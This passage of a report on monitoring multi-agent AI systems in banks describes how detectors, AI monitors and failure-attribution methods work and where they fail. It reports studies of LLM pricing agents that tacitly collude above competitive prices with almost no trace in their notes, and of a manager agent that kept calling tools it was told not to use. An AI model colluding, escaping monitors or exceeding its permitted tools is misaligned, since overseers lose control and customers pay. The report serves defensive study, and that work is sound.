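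| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Extra turns | Trace-level error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The figure of 17.2 is Kim and colleagues' estimate, based on the text in the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible when a single agent already fails more than half the tasks. Kim and colleagues put the increase in failed tasks at 1.1 to 1.3 times, and in the overall averages only the independent arrangement falls in that range. In their statistical model, trace-level amplification had no significant effect of its own on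 performance (p = 0.66).

The results for finance were much better. On Finance Agent, a set of 50 tasks at the level of a junior analyst, one agent solved 34.9% and the centralised arrangement solved 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. Even independent agents gained 57%. The tasks divide naturally, so one agent can read company filings while another looks for news about regulation. On planning tasks in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every arrangement of several agents did 39% to 70% worse than one agent.

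Assessing a loan resembles both kinds of task, since some of its agents can work in parallel and others have to wait for earlier results. The finance result is therefore weak evidence that splitting up a loan application reduces errors, but it does suggest that an orchestrator should check results before passing them on. In the loan example, the orchestrator relayed the £12m without checking it, so the bank's centralised arrangement lacked its main benefit.

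### Coordination without messages

Agents can also influence each other through something they all observe, such as a price. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studied this in a simulated market where two competing firms each had a separate agent to set prices. In every period, both agents set their prices, saw both prices and their own firm's sales and profit, and wrote notes for their next turn. They couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer program.

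If each unit costs 1 to make, the researchers' demand formula gives a competitive price of about 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. In 42 runs of 300 periods each, the GPT-4 agents typically settled above the competitive price, although the researchers had only told them to maximise long-run profit.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. In half the runs, the instructions repeated that the agent shouldn't do anything to undermine profitability. In the other half, they mentioned that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. The first wording led to higher prices, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither version would look suspicious to someone reviewing the instructions.

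To find out why the agents kept prices high, Fish and colleagues restored the market to an earlier point and replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 such trials, the agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time, which could have affected prices, but the opposite effects of the two kinds of sentence suggest that their content mattered.

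The evidence that agents punished each other's price cuts is weaker. After a competitor cut its price by 1, agents cut theirs by an average of about 0.10 with the first wording and 0.02 with the second. This pattern fits punishment, but it explains only a small part of how prices moved.

A monitor that searched the agents' plans for signs of collusion would have found very little. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences, about one in 370, mentioned a price war. The researchers report that their findings also hold with GPT-5.2, so the results aren't peculiar to an old model.

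#### Trading algorithms

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar pattern in a simulated financial market. Their traders were reinforcement learning programs, not language models. Such programs try different actions and learn to prefer those that have been profitable. Each trader had private information about what an asset was worth. Trading heavily on that information moves the price and reveals the information to others, so the traders earn more as a group if they all hold back. The programs learned to hold back and made profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent".

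In discussion slides on the paper, Yang (2025) names two possible explanations from economic theory. In a price-trigger equilibrium, traders hold back until a price movement suggests that somebody has traded too heavily, and then punish everyone by trading heavily themselves. In an experience-based equilibrium, each trader does what seems best from its own experience and may never discover that another action would earn more, so the pattern can arise without any fear of punishment.

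#### Objections and later work

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion". He argues that collusion requires a secret agreement, and Dou and colleagues themselves rule out any agreement. Fish and colleagues avoid this objection by defining collusion more broadly, as any prices or profits above competitive levels that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. Brown's point matters for deciding whether anyone broke the law, but it matters less for observability, since customers pay the higher price under either definition.

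A more serious objection is that these markets are very simple. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that theirs leaves out many real-world complexities. Prices stayed high when they tested random disturbances, unequal demand and different pricing agents, but they did not test a real market.

Later studies have tested agents in other settings. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents in a market with several products chose how much to sell instead of what to charge, and divided the market among themselves. Researchers still disagree about how robust such results are. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites both a paper titled *On the fragility of AI agent collusion* and one arguing that the risk of collusion justifies certifying agents before they make market decisions.

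*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) explains why the results for language models attracted attention. Older pricing algorithms often needed long training, and competitors could exploit them, while a language model can start setting prices from ordinary written instructions.

### A complete message log with nothing in it

In the pricing experiment, a complete log of messages between the agents would be empty. A log of their actions would contain only prices, each of which a manager could defend. The communication graph would have no arrows between the two agents, unless the bank showed the market price as a shared entry that both write to and read from.

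To see this kind of pattern, a bank needs a record of what each agent observed before it acted, including public information such as competitors' rates. It also needs an estimate of the competitive rate as a benchmark. The researchers knew the competitive price because they had written the demand formula, but nobody has such a formula for business loans. Without a benchmark, the bank can't tell from the records alone whether high rates reflect coordination or higher costs.

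The bank can partly test why an agent's price stays high by restoring the agent to an earlier point and replaying its decisions against a competitor that never reacts to its price. If the agent then cuts its price, the original competitor's reactions were probably helping to keep it high.

### What carries over to agents inside one bank

These experiments took place in simulated markets, mostly between separate firms, so their prices and profits are weak evidence of how agents that work for the same bank would behave. The loan agents don't compete for customers, and the credit agent gains nothing when the pricing agent raises the rate. Competition law also generally treats coordination within one company differently from coordination between rivals.

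The mechanism can still apply wherever a bank's agents pursue separate goals and see each other's results. Suppose one agent prices overdrafts and another prices short-term business loans. Customers can often use either, and each agent has instructions to maximise the long-run profit of its own product. If each sees the other's rates every week, both could learn to keep their rates high. The bank might welcome the profit at first, but the rates could breach its fair-pricing policy, and no manager would have decided on them.

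The sensitivity to wording probably carries over as well. A bank that edits one agent's instructions should therefore retest the whole group, because testing only the edited agent would miss any change in how the others respond to it.

The treasury case needs even fewer assumptions. The agents only have to receive the same signal, interpret it similarly and have limits that add up to more than the bank can tolerate. They don't have to learn or respond to each other. This kind of herding is therefore a more immediate concern for a bank than collusion between its own agents.

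### Why these patterns are hard to track

The number of possible groups grows much faster than the number of agents. Twelve agents can form 4,083 different groups of two or more, and fifty can form about 10¹⁵. Larger teams also generate more activity. Kim and colleagues estimate that a team of ten would need about 157 turns for a task that takes a single agent about seven. A bank can't check every group, so it has to choose those that could do the most damage, such as all the agents that draw on the same limit.

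Nobody can describe most of these faults in advance. Besides breaching the desk limit, the same agents could run out of cash in one currency or leave all their money with one counterparty. Detectors of unusual behaviour can work without an exact description of the fault, but they need a reliable picture of normal behaviour.

A new model or a reworded instruction can change how the group behaves, as the pricing experiment shows, and older data is then a poor guide. Some of these changes are outside the bank's control. Members of the AI Consortium discussed how suppliers often update their products at short notice. If all twelve treasury agents use the same supplier's model, one update could change all of them at once.

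Closer monitoring of each agent wouldn't solve the problem either. One member of the consortium suggested that, as errors become harder to detect, firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time as well as its outputs. This could have caught the document agent's misreading, but in the treasury case it would have found nothing wrong with any of the twelve agents.

Some of the effects also don't appear in the bank's own records. If agents at other banks react to the same headline, they may withdraw their deposits from the troubled bank in the same minute, and it could run out of cash. The treasury desk's records would show the £60m it withdrew and perhaps a falling share price, but not what the other agents did or why. Even a perfect internal trace couldn't show how much the desk's withdrawals contributed to the run.

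## Detecting abnormal group behaviour in time to act

A monitor (a rule, statistical detector or AI model that reads telemetry and raises alerts) is most useful before a step that the bank can't undo. In the trace of the wholesaler's loan, the document agent returned the misread revenue at 14.1 seconds and the payment tool started 23 seconds later. The twelve treasury agents moved £60m within a minute. Nobody can read an alert, investigate it and respond that quickly, so the monitor must be able to hold a payment until somebody has looked at it.

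| Method | What it needs | Misread revenue | Twelve treasury agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on a group total | A shared running total | No, because £600,000 breaks no limit | Yes, at the ninth transfer |
| Comparison with permitted steps | A definition of the permitted sequence | No, because every step was in order | No, if each agent's run counts separately |
| Anomaly detection on a graph | Many normal runs | No, because the graph looks normal | Only if one graph covers all twelve |
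| AI model that reads the trace | The full text and the source documents | Possibly, if it can see page 7 | Only if it gets all twelve traces and the desk limit |

### Limits on group totals

A program that enforces a group limit has to check the total and update it in a single step. The two restaurant loans went wrong because both agents read the remaining £5m before either had recorded its own loan. For the treasury desk, a safe version works as follows:

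1. An agent asks to move £5m.
2. The program locks the desk's running total, so that no other request can change it, and adds the £5m.
3. If the new total is at most £40m, the program reserves the amount and unlocks the total. Otherwise it refuses the transfer or refers it to a person.
4. If the transfer later fails, the program releases the reserved amount.

This limit has no effect until the desk has moved £40m. The bank could get an earlier warning by counting how many agents move money in the same hour. If the agents acted independently and each moved money in 10% of hours, six or more would do so together in about one hour in 1,850, or roughly once in a working year. An alert at six agents would therefore rarely go off by chance, but it would go off more often in practice because month-end gives the agents ordinary reasons to act together. In the example, the ninth transfer comes only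 seconds after the sixth, so the alert would also have to pause further transfers automatically.

### Comparing steps with the permitted sequence

Process mining uses a log of timestamped events to reconstruct how a process ran. One of its techniques, conformance checking, compares each run with a permitted sequence and identifies steps that are missing, extra or out of order. For the loan, the sequence might require the identity and credit checks before the payment.

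Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, applied process mining to a small calculator built at IBM Research. It had three agents, a decomposer, a calculator and a manager. The manager was instructed to delegate the work and not to call tools. The researchers ran the system 290 times on the same sum, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. In most runs, the manager used the arithmetic tools itself. The calculator agent sometimes called a tool for parentheses, although the sum contained none, because the model had added some.

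The manager agent still called some tools after the researchers gave it an empty tool list. It stopped only when they also rewrote the task and the manager's description. A bank would want to know about such a breach even if every answer was right, because a manager agent that sets interest rates itself bypasses the pricing agent's controls.

The researchers also calculated how many runs a developer needs in order to see rare behaviour. If a path occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing a path that occurs once in 100 runs, the developer needs 299 runs. For a path that occurs once in 2,000 runs, the developer needs about 5,990. A lender with 20,000 applications a day would reach that number in a few hours.

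*Agent Behavior Mining* (Vu, Körner and colleagues, 2026) tested a process closer to ordinary business. Four agents at a simulated coffee shop took orders, managed stock, made drinks and handled refunds. Workshop participants generated 371 runs, including some with faults the researchers had induced. Conformance checking found an order agent that skipped calculating the total and a barista agent that skipped its time estimate. Of the 18 practitioners who took part, 78% chose the comparison of different paths as the most valuable information. The study didn't measure how accurately they judged the runs, so it is better evidence of interest in the method than of its reliability.

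A bank may not need a separate logging system for process mining, since *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) applies it to ordinary OpenTelemetry traces. But process mining would not flag the wholesaler's loan, because its steps were in the right order. The bank could require agents to compare the revenue with page 7 as a separate step, but the log would show only whether the step happened, not whether the agent did it properly.

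The treasury agents would pass because process mining groups events into cases, usually one for each task, so their twelve withdrawals would count as twelve ordinary cases. If the bank treated everything the desk did in an hour as one case, that case would contain twelve withdrawals from the same bank within a minute, unlike any normal hour.

### Detecting unusual graphs

Anomaly detection learns what normal activity looks like and flags activity that differs from it. For a group of agents, it can use the communication graph.

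*SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a system that draws a graph of the links that the design permits, then builds a second graph from live telemetry. AI models check the agents' prompts, tool calls and messages to each other. The system also compares routes through the graph with a library of known dangerous routes. If a route matches but the earlier checks found nothing, the system repeats those checks with a stricter threshold and refers any case still in doubt to security staff.

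The tests covered an email assistant and Magentic-One, a general-purpose group of agents. The system detected both attacks on the email assistant. These attacks followed the same routes as ordinary replies, so the system had to examine the content to distinguish the two. The researchers created the attacks themselves, and two successes are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, tested a later graph-based detector on a much larger scale. It works as follows:

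1. The software turns each run into a graph whose points are steps. The arrows show order, delegation, data flow and messages.
2. One neural network summarises what the steps were, and another summarises how they connect. Training uses normal runs, together with copies that the software has altered to break one rule, for example by removing a hand-off.
3. The software sorts the normal runs into 150 clusters, because runs can be normal in many different ways.
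4. It compares each new run with the clusters. If z is the combined summary of the run and cₖ is the centre of cluster k, the score is the smallest value of ‖z − cₖ‖², the squared distance to the nearest cluster.
5. If the score exceeds a threshold set from the normal runs, the software raises an alert.

The detector flagged 89.4% of 808 faulty runs and 0.89% of 562 normal ones. With one cluster instead of 150, it found about a third fewer faults. Its slowest average time was about a tenth of a second per step, which is fast enough to hold a payment.

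There are good reasons to doubt that the detector would do as well in a bank. All the normal runs came from one collection of data and all the faulty runs from three others, so the detector may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. It detected every faulty run in two of those three collections, which fits this explanation. Testing it on normal runs from the same sources as the faulty ones would show how much this matters. The false alarm rate depends on just five runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2%.

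Zhang and colleagues found that the detector was weakest on faults whose runs closely resembled normal ones. The wholesaler's loan is such a case, because the detector uses features such as an agent's role, the tool it used and the step's status, and none of these changes when £1.2m becomes £12m. The detector would also miss the treasury agents if it received twelve separate graphs. The bank would have to join the graphs through the accounts they share, so that all twelve arrows led away from the same troubled counterparty bank.

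### Cheap warnings while the agents are working

Simple rules can detect some signs of trouble without training a detector. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied an orchestrator, a search agent and an execution agent that answered questions together. Its rules raised a warning when the agents repeated an action, found no new information, lacked evidence or had several tool failures in a row.

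The system attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. It produced a usable answer in 98 runs and failed in 67. The rules had raised a warning in 56 of the failed runs. On average, these 56 runs used 58.1% of their tokens after the first warning, so stopping or redirecting them could have saved many tokens.

However, the paper's counts for each difficulty level add up to 83 runs with warnings. This means 27 of the runs that ended with a usable answer also had a warning, a false alarm rate of 28%. Usable answers may also be wrong. An AI grader compared 30 of them with the reference answers and judged only 12 to be right.

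In a follow-up, the researchers used the warnings to make the agents vary their searches or look for evidence. The share of tokens used after the first warning was 30.4%, compared with 63.8% for tasks of the same difficulty in the main experiment. But the 30.4% comes from a single run, because only one of the ten tasks both failed and triggered a warning. The main experiment's evidence that warnings often come early is stronger than the follow-up's evidence that acting on them works.

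These rules would help a bank detect agents that get stuck. They would miss the loan, which reached the wrong result without getting stuck, and the treasury agents, which each finished quickly.

### How well AI models judge a trace

An AI model can read the content of a trace, which most other methods ignore. If it received page 7 and the extracted figure, it might notice the decimal point. Experiments on more general tasks give reason for caution.

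*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 detectors on 17,180 actions by agents in simulated escape rooms. The agents had to find clues, solve mathematics or coding problems and adjust instruments. Each puzzle had a known solution, so software could label every action as right or wrong. About 20% of the actions were wrong.

The comparison used AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty action a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

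| What the detector had to learn from | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | An AI model (Gemma 4) | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | A graph-based detector | 0.70 |
| Normal actions and a few labelled faults | A small neural network | 0.80 |
| All the labelled training data | Decision trees | 0.88 |

Showing the AI models three normal and three faulty examples raised their best score only to 0.63. The models were all open-weight, with at most 31 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. The trained detectors' scores in the table may be too high, because the researchers split individual actions at random between training and testing. A detector could therefore train on some steps of a run and be tested on the others.

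Other results on AI judges are similar. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study that tested five AI judges, with five prompting strategies, on runs that had only appeared to succeed. No combination scored above 0.65. The same paper points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, which makes it harder to catch with detectors that look for loops or unusual routes.

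The first mistake in a run, such as the misread revenue in the loan, is the one a bank would most like to catch, but it is also the hardest to find. In runs with several mistakes, the detectors in Ma and colleagues' comparison found 29% of the first mistakes on average, against 47% of those in the middle.

The better methods need labelled faults, which are scarce. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) collected 5,169 examples from two multi-agent systems, but Ma and colleagues note that neither dataset is public. A bank could create its own labelled faults by planting errors in copies of old applications.

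None of the experiments in this section used lending or treasury agents. The closest evidence on financial tasks comes from Khatchadourian's *DFAH-Bench*, where one of the two AI models that checked banking actions was correct only slightly more than half the time.

### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts if faults are rare. Suppose a bank's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, of which 0.1%, or 100, are faulty. A detector that catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 2% of normal runs would raise 90 true alerts and 1,998 false ones (2% of 99,900), so only about 4% of its alerts would be true.

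In general, the share of alerts that are real is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f), where p is the share of runs that are faulty, r is the share of faults that the detector catches and f is its false alarm rate. The table shows the effect of changing one part of the example.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| The detector catches every fault | 100 | 1,998 | 5% |
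| It has the rates measured for Skynet | 89 | 889 | 9% |
| It checks only the 10,000 riskiest runs, 0.5% of which are faulty | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| Its false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| An independent second detector with the same rates checks each alert | 81 | 40 | 67% |

Catching more faults hardly helps, because the false alerts come from the far larger number of normal runs. Checking only the riskiest runs helps more, but in this example half of the faults are among the 90,000 runs that nobody checks.

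The second detector is very effective only if its errors are independent of the first one's. If it repeated half of the first detector's false alarms, 999 false alarms would remain and the share of alerts that are real would drop to 7.5%. It should therefore use different evidence, such as the firm's tax return instead of the trace.

The base rate also explains why experiments can make warnings look more reliable than they would be in a bank. In Li and colleagues' study, two thirds of the runs that triggered a warning failed, but 41% of all runs failed. With the same detection and false alarm rates, a bank where 0.1% of runs are faulty would get about 27,500 false warnings a day, and only 0.3% of its warnings would be real.

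### Using AI to monitor AI

The main argument for AI monitors is that people can't read this many runs. If a reviewer needed five minutes for each run, checking all 100,000 would take 1,042 people working eight-hour days. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the board's June 2026 consultation reached a similar conclusion. An agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and go wrong at any of them, so monitoring these steps may require another AI agent.

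#### Cost

AI monitoring can now use less computing than early figures suggest. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for the classifiers that check its models' outputs from 23% to about 1%. It did this by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on the small share that the light check flagged. These classifiers look for violations of usage policies, so a monitor that compares loan figures with scanned accounts could need more computing.

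A bank can use the same arrangement. At the illustrative prices used earlier, evaluating only 2% of the large lender's calls would cut the yearly cost from £5.5m to about £110,000. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also recommends filtering with fast rules before using slower AI analysis. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) suggests using anomalies to decide when to monitor more closely.

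However, the expensive model never checks what the first filter lets through. A filter that looked for errors, delays and loops would pass the wholesaler's loan. The bank could instead send every loan above a certain size to the expensive model, even if nothing looked unusual.

Ma and colleagues found that AI judges cost about a hundred times as much to run as trained detectors. Their largest model took 6.2 hours on one graphics processor to process 1,345 traces in two tests, or about 17 seconds per trace. At that rate, 100,000 runs a day would keep about 19 processors busy. A large bank could afford this, so accuracy is the more serious problem.

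#### Shared blind spots

If the monitor runs on the same model as the document agent, it may misread the same faint decimal point. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because different models often make the same mistakes. It is better to combine the AI monitor with a check that works differently, such as an ordinary program that compares £12m with last year's revenue without reading the scanned page.

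The monitor can also repeat an agent's mistake after reading its explanation, as seems to have happened with the expired offer in *DFAH-Bench*. A bank could therefore have the monitor extract the revenue from page 7 before showing it the document agent's answer.

A monitor that works for one agent may fail for another. In Ma and colleagues' tests, one AI judge's AUROC varied by almost 0.38 depending on which model had produced the traces. This is another reason to repeat monitoring tests when an agent's model changes.

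#### Who checks the monitor

The bank needs to measure how well its AI monitor detects faults without relying on the monitor's own judgement. Adding a second AI monitor to watch the first doesn't solve this, because the second would need checking too. Staff can instead plant faults in copies of old applications, by changing a figure or removing a warning, and run the copies through a test version of the system. If the monitor catches 90 of 100 planted faults, its true detection rate for faults of that type is probably between 83% and 95%.

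Reviewing random runs that the monitor passed is a much weaker test when faults are rare. In the example above, the monitor misses 10 faults among 97,912 unflagged runs. A team that read 500 of these runs would have only a 5% chance of finding a fault. But planted faults test only for problems that somebody has imagined, so a small random sample is still worthwhile.

Instructions hidden in customers' documents can also mislead a monitor that reads them. The bank can limit the damage by letting the monitor hold payments but not release or change them.

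### What people can do with the alerts

Reviewing the 2,088 daily alerts in the example would take 22 people, at five minutes per alert. Each person would review 96 alerts a day, of which about four would be real. A reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96% of the time and would seem more productive than a careful colleague.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They add that reviewing what agents do also requires knowledge of the business. A person who reviews an onboarding decision has to judge whether it was defensible or discriminatory, which is harder than sorting alerts by urgency.

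When a person must approve actions before they happen and nearly every request is fine, the danger is that approving becomes routine. Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that the rise of agentic AI challenged the idea of a "human-in-the-loop". Their doubts apply most strongly to approving every action, because the bank would pay for many reviewers and get little scrutiny from each.

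It makes more sense to have people make fewer, larger decisions. The Asian Banker describes a bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting fraud. The underlying system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, but the fraud team only has to approve each new rule before it takes effect. The board's consultation also recommends human approval, or approval by two people, when an agent's transaction exceeds a threshold value.

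An alert should make the reviewer's decision easier. For the loan, the reviewer should see page 7 next to the £12m figure, because the credit agent's tidy summary would only encourage approval. The bank should also group alerts with the same cause. If a software update triggers 500 identical alerts, one person can investigate the update instead of 22 people closing the alerts one by one. The bank can plant faults to check whether reviewers are still paying attention.

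Even a correct and early alert is useless if nobody has to respond to it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, describes such a case. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named an error in its order-routing software. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

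One of the eight servers that ran Knight's software still had old code on it. Once trading began, that server sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected the account to any control that would have blocked further orders. A bank's treasury desk would need both a named person who must respond to each alert and an automatic pause if that person doesn't respond in time.

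## Finding which agent and which step caused a failure

An alert or a default shows that something went wrong with a loan, but the bank still has to find out where. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. Researchers usually use a counterfactual definition, in which a step caused the failure if correcting it would have led to success.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, turned this into a formal test. Let τ be the record of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. For agent i at step t, the test works as follows:

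1. Keep every step before t as it was.
2. Replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one.
3. Adjust the later steps to fit the correction, and call the new run τ′.
4. If Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0, the pair (i, t) is a decisive error.
5. If several pairs pass the test, choose the one with the smallest t.

### Three answers for one loan

In one version of the wholesaler's loan, the document agent marked the £12m "low confidence" and the orchestrator left the mark out of its summary. The failure is that the bank paid out £600,000 against its own policy.

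| Step | Correction | What would have followed |
|---|---|---|
| The document agent misreads page 7 | It returns £1.2m | The cap is £300,000 and the credit agent refuses the loan |
| The orchestrator drops the mark | It passes the mark on | The credit agent refers the loan to an officer, who opens page 7 |
| The credit agent accepts the figure | It compares £12m with page 7 | It finds £1.2m and refuses the loan |

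Each correction would have prevented the payment, so the counterfactual alone isn't enough to choose between them. Under the earliest-step rule, the document agent is at fault, but that rule is only a convention. A bank that wants to prevent the next bad loan may care more about the orchestrator, because any document agent will misread some faint figures and the mark was there to catch those errors. The credit agent may not have made a mistake, since its instructions didn't require it to open page 7.

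The answer can also depend on how the test treats later steps. Zhang and colleagues adjust them "to ensure correctness", while *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets the run unfold from the corrected step. Suppose the credit agent had also used an outdated policy that capped loans at 60% of revenue. With the true revenue, the cap would have been £720,000, and the agent would still have approved the loan. If the test also corrects the outdated policy, the misreading is decisive. If it lets the run unfold, no single step is decisive, because the agent would still approve the loan after correcting only the misreading, or after correcting only the policy, which would set the cap at £3m, a quarter of the misread £12m.

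*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which introduces a test set called TraceElephant, defines the cause differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation ends in failure. When the document agent returned £12m, another agent or a loan officer could still have caught the mistake. Failure became inevitable only when the payment tool sent the money, more than 20 seconds later. Under this definition, the payment agent caused the failure, although it had followed its instructions. A bank that buys an attribution tool should find out which definition the tool uses.

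### What kinds of failure occur

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) presents MAST, a list of 14 ways that groups of agents fail, sorted into three categories. To build it, Cemri and Pan collected more than 1,600 traces from seven popular frameworks and analysed 150 in detail. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers build categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list.

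The human annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A language model then labelled the whole collection, and its agreement with people was lower, at 0.77.

| Group | Share of failures | A matching fault in the loan |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | The process has no step that compares the revenue with page 7 |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | The orchestrator drops the mark |
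| Checking of results | 23.5% | The credit agent accepts the figure unchecked |

Coordination and checking together account for 55.8% of the failures, so a bank that tests each agent alone would miss many of them. The design group, which accounts for the other 44.2%, includes agents that disobey their task description or repeat a step, so that figure isn't the share of failures that the designers caused.

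*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case that closely resembles the missing check in the loan. Agents worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't verify that the earlier ones had found substantive evidence, and the group committed to a confident forecast.

MAST may fit a bank less well when some of the agents belong to a supplier. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST was based on systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Agents that keep private records and serve different firms can fail in ways MAST has no category for.

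The frequencies also depend on the tasks. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A sample of 50 runs included every broad category but only 81% of the detailed types, and finding 99% took 2,000 runs. Misread evidence and poor information sharing, the two faults in the wholesaler's loan, were among the rarest. They may be more common in a bank that processes many scanned documents, but a review of 50 failures could still miss them.

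### Naming the agent and naming the step

To test how well language models can locate the fault in a particular run, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled most of the systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a system designed by hand, and have 5 to 130 steps.

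Three experts named the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, which took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion, so the reference answers depend partly on judgement.

Zhang and colleagues then tested GPT-4o on the logs in three ways. In the first, it received the whole log at once. In the second, it received one step at a time and stopped at the first step it labelled a mistake. In the third, it repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows the percentage of correct results when GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer to the original question.

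| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| One step at a time | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Repeated halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

On the short logs, all three methods were worse than random guessing at naming the step. According to the paper, every method beat random guessing at naming the agent, but reading one step at a time failed to do this on the short logs. The best results in the abstract are 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Both are averages over several settings, and no single method achieved both.

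A model can name the right agent without understanding the failure, because there are few agents and each acts many times. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) repeated the whole-log test on the long logs. GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%, so it found the step in only about one in nine of the cases where it named the right agent. In the loan example, an engineer told only that the orchestrator was at fault would still have ten messages to search.

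The results are more useful when combined across many runs. All three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. A bank could count the failures attributed to each agent to decide which one to improve first, provided the errors aren't skewed toward one agent.

### How much the methods have improved

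By August 2026, the best methods located the step in about half of the short logs. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 55.2%. Their method works as follows:

1. One AI agent reads the log and groups related steps into points on a graph.
2. It draws an arrow wherever a later point reused earlier work in a way connected with the failure, and notes what the later point inherited and what harm followed.
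3. A second agent compares the graph with the log, and a third corrects any errors.
4. Another agent starts at a suspicious point and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier point only if the original log confirms the connection.

For the loan, an arrow labelled "revenue of £12m" would lead from the document agent to the credit agent. The last agent could start with the £3m cap and follow the arrow back to the misread page.

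The table shows the paper's results for methods that were not given the right answer. AgenTracer is a small model trained on synthetic failures to find faults. CHIEF also turns the log into a graph, but with a fixed structure. RAFFLES divides the judgement among several AI evaluators.

| Method | Model | Step, short logs | Agent, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
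| AgenTracer | Qwen3-8B | 37.3 | 63.7 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
| Whole log at once | Claude Opus 5 | 46.4 | 67.2 | 22.4 | 50.0 |
| RAFFLES | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.6 | not given | 22.4 | not given |
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.6 | 68.8 | 29.3 | 72.4 |
| Adaptive influence graph | Claude Opus 5 | 55.2 | 71.2 | 29.3 | 63.8 |

Much of the progress since GPT-4o seems to come from better models, since Opus 5 scores 46.4% with just the raw log. The influence graph holds the record, with 69 of 125 failures located, but RAFFLES located 65 of 126, and the difference could easily be due to chance. On the long logs, the graph found 17 of 58 steps, the same number as a 2025 method that used GPT-4o.

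Bakish and colleagues also report that 84% of their answers on the short logs were within three steps of the right one. This is a lenient measure for short logs, because a range of three steps either side can cover seven of the ten steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore did not apply it to the short logs.

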